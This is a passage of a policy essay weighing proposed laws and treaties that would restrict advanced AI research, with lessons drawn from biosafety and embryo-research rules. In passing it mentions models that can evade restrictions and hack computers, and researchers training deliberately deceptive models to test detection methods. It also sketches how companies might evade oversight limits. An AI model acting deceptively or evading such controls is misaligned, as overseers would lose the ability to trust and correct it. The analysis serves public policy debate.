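Recklessness is an awkward standard for AI abilities, because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training. A company that tests thoroughly and finds a listed trait knows that it possesses an illegal system, while one that tests less can say it didn't know, at least until the warning signs become too obvious to ignore. The sponsors evidently expect laboratories to find such traits, since they want the new department to supervise their removal. But before reporting a trait, a developer would want a written guarantee that the report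 would not lead to prosecution. The British draft requires ministers to set up a scheme of this kind for accidental results.

Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a common name for forced dissolution. The British draft would allow life sentences for individuals but only fine companies. Sanders and Casar compare their prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison makes sense if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but the company with the office assistant might build a prohibited system by accident while making something else, which doesn't happen with nuclear weapons.

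### The pause on advanced AI

Alongside the permanent bans, the bill would temporarily stop work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Training at that level would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month, and by outside estimates GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023. The pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly.

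The end of the pause depends on the politicians who fund and staff the department. President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and an administration with his views might not want to set up such a department. But leaving it empty would keep the pause in force, so an administration that wanted AI development to resume would have to staff it.

The pause applies to any model above a compute threshold, even a harmless one, while the precursor ban, as Reason describes it, applies to systems of any size that have a listed trait. A company could therefore avoid the pause by training more efficiently, but this would not exempt it from the precursor ban.

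Some people who take the risks seriously would accept the pause but not the permanent ban. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, favours an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. He wrote on the day of the first announcement, before the sponsors had published the text. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". But several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti quotes one of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the current path will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

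### Safety researchers and government testers

The sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for academic, safety or government research. Without one, the ban on possession would create serious problems for people who study dangerous systems. Outside evaluators test models because the models may be able to hack or automate research, so the evaluators could be possessing banned systems. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people to check whether their methods detect the deception, and they would be developing a banned system.

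Federal testers are probably at less legal risk. American courts generally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress shows otherwise, and the new department could hardly monitor dangerous capabilities without access to the systems that have them. Universities and nonprofits could not rely on this presumption.

An exemption should be easier to write for the American bill than for the British one, because it could specify who may hold which system and under what security. For example, it might let a registered laboratory keep a deceptive model on an isolated computer and use it only for tests. An exemption from the British ban would have to separate good research goals from bad ones, which is difficult when the research is dual-use.

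### Would the ban cover today's models?

Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. In September the sponsors stated that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities, and either one is enough for a system to be banned. If the sponsors are right, leading laboratories would be breaking the law by keeping their products as soon as the ban took effect.

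A defender of the bill could read the first trait more strictly, since automating "the process" of AI research might mean automating all of it, and Anthropic denies that its models can yet develop a successor on their own. But the phrase "greatly accelerate" would still cover partial automation. Reason allows that people could argue over whether a doubled rate of improvement, which is METR's estimate, counts as "greatly," though a tool that doubled the speed of most other kinds of research surely would. The strict reading also doesn't address hacking, which several companies' models managed in the summer.

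A bolder reply is that the bill is meant to stop current practice. Sanders said in September that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the ..." He was defending the bill as a whole, but the remark applies here too. Today's models are already doing AI research, so a law that spared all of them would allow the process he fears to continue. Covering existing models therefore need not be a drafting mistake.

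It doesn't justify the ban on possession, however. Hitting the brakes would mean no longer developing more capable systems, whereas this ban would make companies withdraw or cripple the ones they have. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But many medical researchers would lose the general models they use, because the same models write code for AI laboratories.

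The plan for charters is also hard to reconcile with a ban on today's models, because there is little point in a department that approves advanced AI if every advanced system has a forbidden trait. Perhaps the sponsors expect companies to remove the traits first. Companies may be able to remove some abilities that help with weapons, but AI research consists largely of programming, statistics and reading papers, and a model that was no use for it would probably be poor at ordinary software work.

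Congress could instead ban systems that do measurably more AI research unaided than the best models did on the day the Act passed. That would come much closer to sharply slowing AI development, but it would still allow people to use today's models to speed up research, which supporters of the bill might find unacceptable.

### What each bill would miss

A team that spends two years trying to build an automated AI researcher and fails would have committed a crime under the British draft, because its members pursued a forbidden goal. They would not have developed a system with the capacity that the American bill forbids. They might still be punished, since the sponsors' summary says there would be penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate" the prohibitions. But American courts usually convict people of an attempt only if they intended the forbidden result and took a substantial step towards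 it, so when the work fails, prosecutors would have to prove purpose under the American bill too.

If a company's office assistant turns out to be excellent at AI research, the American bill covers the model but the British ban on accelerants does not, though the company might be reckless under clause 7 of the British draft. A British laboratory could also lawfully use a very capable model if a researcher approved each stage, but the same model would be illegal in America because of what it could do without the researcher.

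The American bill restricts theoretical work less than the British draft does. A mathematician who publishes a cheaper way to train research agents has not developed, possessed, funded or deployed a system. Under the British draft, her position would depend on her aim and on how a court read clause 14. The American bill is therefore much easier to comply with for scientists who never build AI systems. The drawback is that neither bill would stop laboratories abroad from using her method.

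Scientists who use AI as a tool would do worse under the American bill. The hospital group with the scan-reading model could keep that model, which has none of the listed traits, but might lose the agent that improves it and have to do that work more slowly. The group would have less reason to fear prosecution than under the British draft, because no American company could legally supply the agent.

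Another difficulty with banning capacities, which a ban on goals avoids, is that what a model can do depends partly on the software around it. A free program that gave a model a better memory might let it run experiments for a week instead of an hour. Everyone who had a copy of that model could then possess a banned system without having done anything. A workable law would need to specify the tests, the software and computing power allowed in them, and how long owners have to comply after a result changes.

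### Casar's narrower bill

In a later interview, released on 11 November, Casar called for a smaller law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that would apply until people had better control of the situation. He described it as "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. Ro Khanna's planned ban on self-improving AI is similar. According to Stan, it is part of the Human Control Over AI Act, which would add criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary and part of a wider law on the AI industry.

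Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters of S. 5493 will have to start again whichever version they prefer. They will also need to define recursive self-improvement. When the interviewer asked how a ban on it would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term only once and never defines it.

The simplest skinny bill would keep only the first of the six precursor traits. That would solve the problem of the poker program, but possessing a model that greatly accelerates AI research would remain a crime, so Reason's objection would still apply.

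Alternatively, Congress could ban only the use of a model to do a substantial part of the work of building the next one. A company might still be free to sell the model to accountants and hospitals. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period regulates the same use for a limited time. A ban on this use would deal with the feedback loop directly and leave existing products alone. But a court would have to decide how much of the work the AI did and who directed it, as under the British draft.

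The wording would also need care, because a law that only barred a company from using a model to develop that model's own successor would let two companies use their models to improve each other's. Congress could close this loophole by forbidding the use of AI to improve any AI model, but the ban would then cover the hospital's scan reader again, unless the law also exempted small models.

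## The case for a list of restricted research kept by an expert body

Any legislature that tries to write a permanent definition of dangerous AI research will run into the problems with Casar's skinny bill. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released a draft agreement that would let specialists keep a list of restricted research and revise it as the field changes. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries could join later. In the published version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, but they believe the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today.

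The agreement defines superintelligence more narrowly than either bill does, as an AI system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. But nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, so Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. The agreement's restrictions on research are therefore no narrower than the bills'.

### Why the drafters would not rely on limits on computing

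The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the American bill's pause. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

If research continued, these limits would weaken every year. The drafters use an estimate that better methods each year cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds. At that rate, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about one chip within two and a half years to keep the same control over what people could train unobserved. A year or two after that, they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. The drafters doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

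Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of average progress. Some approach other than machine learning might need far less computing from the start. More efficient chips would also make data centres easier to hide by reducing their electricity use.

Limits on chips would make it harder to confirm new ideas but would leave people free to develop and publish them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the agreement's lead author, cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed around half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, so the 16-chip limit would not have prevented that work. But Scher also reports that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, which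 the limits would make harder to run.

### What Article VIII covers and leaves free

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names several kinds of work:

- training methods that would "significantly increase" the abilities of general-purpose AI, taking it towards superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to build such systems;
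- ways of spreading training across many scattered computers;
- more powerful or more efficient AI chips;
- new methods of manufacturing AI chips or their components.

The restriction on scattered training is mainly meant to protect verification, because inspectors can count chips in a few large buildings much more easily than in thousands of small ones. The drafters also want to be able to restrict approaches outside machine learning, such as copying the wiring of the brain.

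Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, remains unrestricted if it doesn't advance general abilities. The hospital group could let an AI agent improve the model that reads its scans, as long as the agent itself remained available. The group would be in a safer position than under either bill.

Article VIII restricts research for what it might achieve, whether a person or an AI system does it. This avoids the British draft's loophole over human approval, because a better training method would still be restricted after a researcher signed off on it. But the article would also restrict the work of a doctoral student who, using only pencil and paper, worked out a much cheaper way to train language models. Cheaper training is a common and respectable goal in computer science, so the agreement would affect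 many people whom the British ban on automated research would not.

The technical body that the agreement creates would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research while their government monitored it and made it available for review. No member country could carry out or permit prohibited research, or assist it by funding, teaching or publishing it. The controlled category would suit dual-use work such as Anthropic's April 2026 project. The British draft, by contrast, either lists a goal as an accelerant or does not.

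For larger experiments, the agreement lists what is allowed instead of what is restricted. A training run above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree to it in writing. Every new method would be banned at that scale until the technical body approved it, so nobody would need to predict whether it was dangerous. A laboratory could check the list before starting, which gives it much better notice than a phrase like "significantly increase". But scientists with a harmless new method would have to wait for approval before testing it in a large run.

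### Who may change the list

The Coalition Technical Body would have a Research Controls division with a representative from each member country. The division would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and change the boundaries. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would supervise the technical body, and either country could veto its decisions.

In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change the boundary of restricted research immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Approval would require the consent of both countries, so either could prevent an emergency addition from becoming permanent. Either could also block the removal of an entry, which makes the list hard to shorten.

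The ordinary procedure for changing the definitions is less clear. Article VIII allows the technical body to change them through the process in Article III, but Article III omits Article VIII, probably by mistake, from its list of provisions whose technical definitions the body may propose to change.

The agreement binds governments, so scientists could go to prison only under their own country's law. Article IX requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to restricted areas, tells them what is restricted, and imposes penalties heavy enough to deter them. The agency must also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The agreement doesn't set a prison sentence. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the agreement, suggests that countries might consider treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to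 build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Each country would also have to decide how a new entry becomes part of its criminal law. If a statute forbade whatever was currently on the international list, the director-general could in effect create a crime immediately by adding an entry. Requiring the legislature to approve each entry would prevent this, but new entries would take effect much more slowly. American courts might not accept an automatic link. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as law that judges could enforce.

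### An expert list compared with a statute

The main advantage of an expert list is that the expert body can update it quickly. If someone found a way to train a leading model on a few dozen chips, Congress might take a year to amend the American bill's list of traits, and the method would have spread long before then. British ministers could act faster, but would still need a vote in both Houses.

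An expert body can also write more exact rules, because it can correct them when they go wrong. Scher suggests, for example, that an agreement might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some level on tests of AI research. A laboratory could tell whether it had met the 5% limit. In a statute, such a figure would soon be too strict or too loose. But Article VIII as now written has no rules of this kind. Its terms "significantly" and "dramatically" are about as vague as the British draft's "significantly more likely", and a researcher could not tell from them whether a method that halved the cost of training was legal.

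The right to ask the Research Controls division partly makes up for this. The hospital's lawyer could describe the project and get an answer, instead of guessing and advising the hospital to drop it. But Article VIII doesn't protect someone who relies on a favourable answer if the division later reverses it. A student might be two years into a project when an emergency change makes it illegal. Countries could solve most of this problem by letting officials order an immediate halt but allowing prosecution only of people who continue after receiving notice.

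Accountability is harder to fix. Legislators debate a statute in public, and voters can replace them. The technical body would answer to two governments, but scientists in every other member country would be bound by its decisions even if their own government disagreed. Most of the people best qualified to run it would have worked for the companies it restricts or campaigned for the restrictions. An independent appeal panel and published reasons for each entry would help, though they would also slow the body down.

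Publishing reasons is also risky, because an exact list of forbidden methods, with explanations, would show a secret project which methods the experts thought most promising. The technical body could keep some entries secret, but then researchers couldn't know what to avoid. American nuclear law, the drafters' main precedent, has had this problem since 1946. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. The drafters acknowledge that the doctrine's constitutionality is unsettled. A government case against a magazine that planned to print the secret of the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

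### The companion treaty

MIRI published the companion treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that "substantially increase the risk of an artificial superintelligence being created", including precursor steps. The agreement uses the same definition. Under both texts, whether inspectors may demand entry to a suspected site depends partly on this term, and dangerous AI activities are among the grounds on which countries may use sanctions or, as a last resort, military force. If the term is too vague, the most likely result is a dispute between governments, which could be far more serious than a wrongful prosecution.

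The two texts differ more in what research they restrict. The companion treaty covers any improvement in the methods behind leading models that would make them more capable or increase "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It also covers all research into AI outside machine learning. An engineer who made an existing chatbot slightly cheaper to run would be doing restricted research. This wording is easier to apply than the agreement's, because nobody has to judge whether an improvement is significant, but it restricts a large share of ordinary work in the field. The treaty's article on research has no exception for medicine or other applications, although a separate article lets its agency exempt some training runs.

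The companion treaty also gives power to more countries. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most questions by majority. After an emergency addition to the list, the council would have 24 hours to look for consensus before voting. No country could block the change alone, which would make the list easier to extend or cut.

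### How governments would check

Verification would rely partly on the small number of people able to do this research. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate for everyone relevant. Under the agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on closely related ones, while the researcher's own government watched for misconduct. Officials could also track these people's job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In practice, they would need a register of researchers. The companion treaty would also let them monitor the researchers' whereabouts.

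Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, release from confidentiality agreements, and asylum for themselves and their families. Scher also recommends rewards, citing the American financial regulator's scheme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The drafters worry that governments might see such payments as bribing their citizens to betray them.

A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Under the companion treaty, a majority of the 15 members would be enough. To compensate, the agreement has both countries use their intelligence services to check on each other, though they would surely do this without the agreement.

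Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. Laboratories could register research plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication, and have an AI system search their code for forbidden work. High-risk researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their own phones. One of the more promising ideas is to examine large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover something on a few hidden chips, but inspectors could catch the group when it tried to use the discovery in a large monitored data centre.

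All these checks require someone to recognise restricted research. Scher leaves open what the restrictions should cover and concedes that predicting where a research plan will lead is inherently difficult. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged how hard it is to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. Better monitoring can show inspectors what a laboratory is doing, but they still need a definition to decide whether it is allowed.

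The agreement also went out of date quickly. Its drafters thought it was not obvious that the AI systems of August 2025 could do research that would speed up progress towards superintelligence much. METR's November 2026 estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that this is no longer true. The drafters had warned that governments would then have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more intrusive. Scher proposes automatic screening of requests to AI systems, but running a model takes relatively few chips, so the screening would have to cover nearly all chips. A secret project with a capable enough model would need computers but no human experts, so interviews with researchers would not find it.

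Scher nevertheless expects criminal penalties to cut the effort devoted to leading AI research to about 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. He also concedes that governments could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could harm unrestricted science by applying the rules badly.

### Criticisms and replies

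The drafters agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the damage to research outside AI will be negligible, but accept that restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad. They answer the objection that the agreement would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. This argument supports the agreement only if it would prevent superintelligence. If it failed, the world might end up with both superintelligence and the agreement's surveillance.

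Some critics who also fear superintelligence would prefer slow, supervised development to a halt that could last decades. They worry that the agreement has no exit plan and that countries could pull out at a dangerous moment. The drafters propose conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe. A country that left would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. One commenter doubted that great powers would accept such terms, noting that the Soviet Union rejected international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War. A drafter replied that he had little confidence in these specific terms, but that governments worried enough to sign would see the matter differently.

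MIRI responds similarly to the objection that governments lack the political will, arguing that the will to adopt a policy is often missing until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. The summary describes a gradual route in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure and only later negotiate limits on research.

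A researcher facing prison needs to know the exact rules before starting work. Such treaties are also defended on the grounds that the details can wait, because countries that share a goal usually manage to settle them, but that may be true only of diplomacy. When a reader suggested clearer ways to define the forbidden research, a member of the drafting team admitted that they had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII, and thought developing some might take a couple of months' work.

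## The case for licensing and review: lessons from biology

Biologists and their regulators have spent more than twenty years working out the kind of detail that Article VIII lacks. Since 2012, the American government has defined dangerous research on germs in at least five ways. Britain has kept one definition for human embryo research since 1990, based on a 14-day limit. For most of that time, neither country banned its field outright. Scientists submitted their plans for review before they started.

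Treating AI the same way would let an authority review risky projects one at a time, while the criminal law would forbid only a few easily recognised acts, such as working without a licence. Reviewers would still have to judge whether a project might bring superintelligence closer, but they would do so in advance, and a mistake would mean a delay for the scientist instead of a prison sentence. Review also suits dual-use work, because reviewers can attach conditions. For example, they might allow a project like Anthropic's in April only on small models.

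The charters in the American bill, the AI agency that Gary Marcus favours and MIRI's category of "controlled" research all contain parts of this idea, and Andy Burnham's independent experts could serve as a licensing authority's inspectors. Unlike the biological rules, which start from the experiment, most of these plans start from the company or the size of the model.

### How American rules came to define a risky experiment

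In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven "experiments of concern" that scientists should submit for review. They included making a vaccine ineffective, making a germ resistant to drugs and making a germ spread more easily. The committee defined the experiments by their results, not their purposes, because someone studying how influenza spreads and someone building a weapon might do the same experiment. The government set up an advisory board but issued no binding policy for eight years.

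That delay mattered in 2011, when two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to pass between mammals. Both had American government funding, but serious debate about the danger began only when their papers were ready to publish. The advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, then changed its mind after the scientists revised the papers. The experiments were already done, so the board could only advise on how much to publish.

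Flu researchers voluntarily halted such work for about a year. In March 2012, during the halt, the government issued its first policy on dual-use biology, which combined a list of 15 germs and toxins with seven kinds of experiment much like Fink's. In February 2013, a month after the researchers resumed, the government released two more sets of rules, which Yandell describes in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

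In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" experiments (those that give a germ new or stronger abilities) that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a review panel in the health department. According to Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and approved almost all of them. The magazine also reports that the government funded gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan throughout the pause, though officials have denied that this work met the definition. The agency that funded experiments also decided whether to send them to the panel, so it had little incentive to flag risks in its own programme.

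The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) contained the most careful definition. Research fell into its main category only if it met three conditions. It had to involve a listed germ or toxin. Scientists had to be able to "reasonably anticipate" one of nine outcomes, such as greater spread, resistance to treatment or the ability to escape detection. And the institution or the funding agency had to judge that somebody could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm.

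For example, a team might have wanted to find out whether the Ebola virus could become resistant to a new drug. Ebola was on the list and resistance was one of the nine results, so the team could mostly determine whether the work needed review without doing any lab work. It still had to judge how likely the result was and how much harm it could do. Under the policy, a result could be reasonably anticipated if experts in the subject would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". They didn't have to be confident of it, but a result that was technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. Research that met all three conditions needed review and a plan to reduce the risk, but it was not a crime.

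A second, stricter category covered work that might create a germ capable of causing a pandemic. It had no fixed list of germs, because a scientist could have avoided review by starting from a harmless virus that the list left out.

Scientists who worried about overregulation received the rules fairly well. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's summary, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), notes that the rules were narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic" they would not deter needed research.

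### From a list to a judgement of risk

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

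The order dropped the list of germs. It covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research aimed for or achieved one of seven results and could have significant consequences for society. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the order cautious support, but that several other experts thought its wording was vague and too broad.

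The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), is the first of these policies to permanently forbid federal funding for a whole class of experiments. It describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven results, if the research could also do significant harm to society. If a project could only "potentially" lead to such a result, an independent body must review it and confirm that it is not in the forbidden class.

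The policy keeps the old test for review, explaining "potential" in the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", which are that experts would expect the result with a non-trivial likelihood. But it doesn't define "substantial risk", the threshold for the ban. A scientist can therefore tell fairly well whether a project needs review, but much less well whether it is allowed.

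The procedure is stronger than the definition. Lead scientists must state in writing whether their project falls in either class. A committee of at least five experts at their institution weighs the risks of any borderline project, and the independent body should then answer within 90 days. Each year that body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists reported no concern, which partly answers the complaint that the panel saw hardly anything. If a project unexpectedly moves into prohibited research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. They can also lose it for failing to recognise a dangerous result they had not anticipated, which seems harsh.

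The department that published the policy considers it a "single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones (ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). Few of the scientists quoted on it agree. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes Lipsitch, who said officials could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, who had been cautiously optimistic in 2024, now thought its purpose was to discourage anything to do with infectious diseases.

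Tuberculosis research shows the effect of removing the list. The 2024 policy expressly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its main list, presumably because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Without a list, nothing exempts research on it. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网, about half of the 40 projects the government has paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis.

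The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps those projects paused until the review body exists and each agency has issued guidance. The guidance was due in mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed none for this policy. The order of events matters for anyone who wants to license AI research, because the government stopped the work before building the body to review it, and so for a year and a half what it called a review system was in practice a ban.

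### Fourteen days

British embryo research has a simpler rule. Scientists need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which must be satisfied that a project needs to use human embryos. No licence can allow them to keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the "primitive streak", whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) explains that the 14 days are counted from the start of the process of creating the embryo, excluding any time it is frozen.

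The penalties follow the same division. Research without a licence carries up to two years in prison, and keeping an embryo past the limit carries up to ten. In both cases the accused would have known the relevant fact at the time. Nobody has to predict what a discovery will lead to. A good motive or an important result makes no difference.

The 14-day limit on embryo research came from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. She accepted that the number was in a sense arbitrary, but not that the committee had chosen it at random. She defended using a number on the grounds that "everyone can count up to 14" and that everyone can keep and examine records (BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026)). A technician and an inspector who look at the same record will reach the same answer, and the technician can reach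 it on day 13, while there is still time to stop.

A countable limit also lets people agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Some of Warnock's contemporaries thought an embryo deserved full protection from fertilisation onward, and others thought it deserved very little at two weeks. Neither group believed anything morally decisive happened on the fourteenth day. In remarks reported by BioEdge, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun calls the rule "a public-policy tool", not a strict line between right and wrong. Similarly, people who disagree wildly about the odds of an AI catastrophe might still agree on a numerical limit for AI legislation.

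The rule was easy to obey partly because, for its first 25 years, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for anything like 14 days. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive to about day 13 and stopped because of the limit. Scientists then began asking Parliament to extend it.

In late 2024 the HFEA recommended letting researchers apply case by case to study human embryos beyond 14 days, up to a maximum of 28, as the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports. Parliament would have to change the limit in law and also remove or alter the reference to the primitive streak, which would otherwise still stop the work at about 14 days. Supporters hope to learn more about pregnancy loss and congenital disorders, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which is conducting its own review of the rule.

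*HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* describes two groups that oppose extending the 14-day limit: people who reject all embryo research, and people who accept the present limit but want scientists to do more with the first 14 days before asking for more time. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, complains that the HFEA pressed for change despite overwhelming opposition in its own consultation. But consultations attract people with strong views, and opinion polls have found the public more open to an extension.

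Even a clear rule may deter some lawful work. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports extending the 14-day limit on embryo research, says that the limit discourages projects that would come close to it, because scientists find it harder to get permission and money for them. A limit counted in days should still deter less lawful work than a standard like "substantial risk", since a scientist who plans to stop on day seven knows that the project is within the limit.

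### What AI regulators could list

An AI version of the American rules would need to replace the list of germs, most obviously with named capabilities, such as being able to run AI experiments unaided. Unlike virologists, who know which virus they have, developers may not know whether a model has such a capability until they have trained and tested it.

Regulators could instead have a public body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test the leading models and list those that can do a substantial part of AI research. Scientists would then need to know only which model they were using. The rules could pair this list with a few kinds of experiment, such as letting a listed model choose changes to how a general-purpose AI system learns. Finally, reviewers would ask whether experts could reasonably anticipate that the project would make AI systems much better at AI research. That question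 concerns a nearer outcome and is easier to answer than whether the project would make superintelligence more likely.

Under such a rule, the hospital group would need no review, even if its agent ran on a listed model, because a scan reader is not a general-purpose system. Anthropic's April project would probably need review, because its agents were designing training methods for language models. The reviewers would look at the plan, perhaps limit the size of the models, and let the project proceed.

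The most capable model is usually one that nobody outside the company has tested. The 2024 biology policy dealt with a similar problem, germs with no official risk group, by covering any that the standard safety manual recommended handling in a high-containment laboratory. AI regulators could likewise apply the rules to every model above a compute threshold until tests showed that the model didn't need them. This would not help much with modified copies of freely available models, which thousands of people make and which can gain abilities that the original lacked.

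### What AI regulators could count

The nearest equivalent to counting days might be counting unsupervised research cycles. In one cycle, an AI system proposes a change to a training method, tests it and uses the result to decide what to try next. A law could allow, say, twenty cycles before a person has to review the work, which would at least set a numerical limit, unlike the British draft's "material stage".

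A cycle, unlike a day, has no fixed size. One might take a few seconds and adjust a single setting, while another might take a month and use an entire data centre. Engineers have used simple programs for years to try thousands of settings automatically, and nobody thinks these programs are dangerous. A limit of twenty cycles would forbid them but allow twenty enormous experiments. A company could also evade the limit by running a thousand agents side by side for one cycle each, or by employing someone to approve the work every nineteenth cycle without reading it.

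Counting computation would avoid some of this. The law could set a fixed limit on the computing that AI systems may use for AI experiments between human reviews. A large experiment would reach the limit quickly, while a small adjustment would barely count toward it. The total could include every agent working on the same project, and computers already log most of what an inspector would need. The law would still need a standard for the reviews, and companies would have an incentive to split one project into many. As methods improved, the same amount of computing would produce more progress, so somebody would have to keep lowering the limit.

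Dario Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve the next one. Like Warnock's 14-day limit, this rule only requires counting days, but it sets a minimum wait for companies rather than a maximum time that scientists may continue. It would slow the cycle of improvement without limiting how far it goes.

Companies could dispute both when a waiting period starts and which uses of the model must wait until it ends. Laboratories already record when fertilisation happens, but companies train models in stages and save many versions along the way, so they could argue about when a model was finished or call it an update to an old one. They could also argue that asking the new model to fix a program does not count as using it to improve the next one. Congress or Parliament could reduce the first problem by starting the clock when the model first passes a specified test,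 and the second by barring all use of the model on the company's training code during the wait.

Of these candidates, a list of models seems the best way to decide who needs a licence, and a computing allowance the best way to limit what licence holders may do without further review. The crimes could then be limited to running a listed experiment without a licence, exceeding the allowance, carrying on after a refusal, and lying to the reviewers. Researchers would normally know when they were doing any of these things. But reviewers would still have to judge which projects to refuse, and none of these candidates would provide a test for that.

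### Where biology is a poor guide

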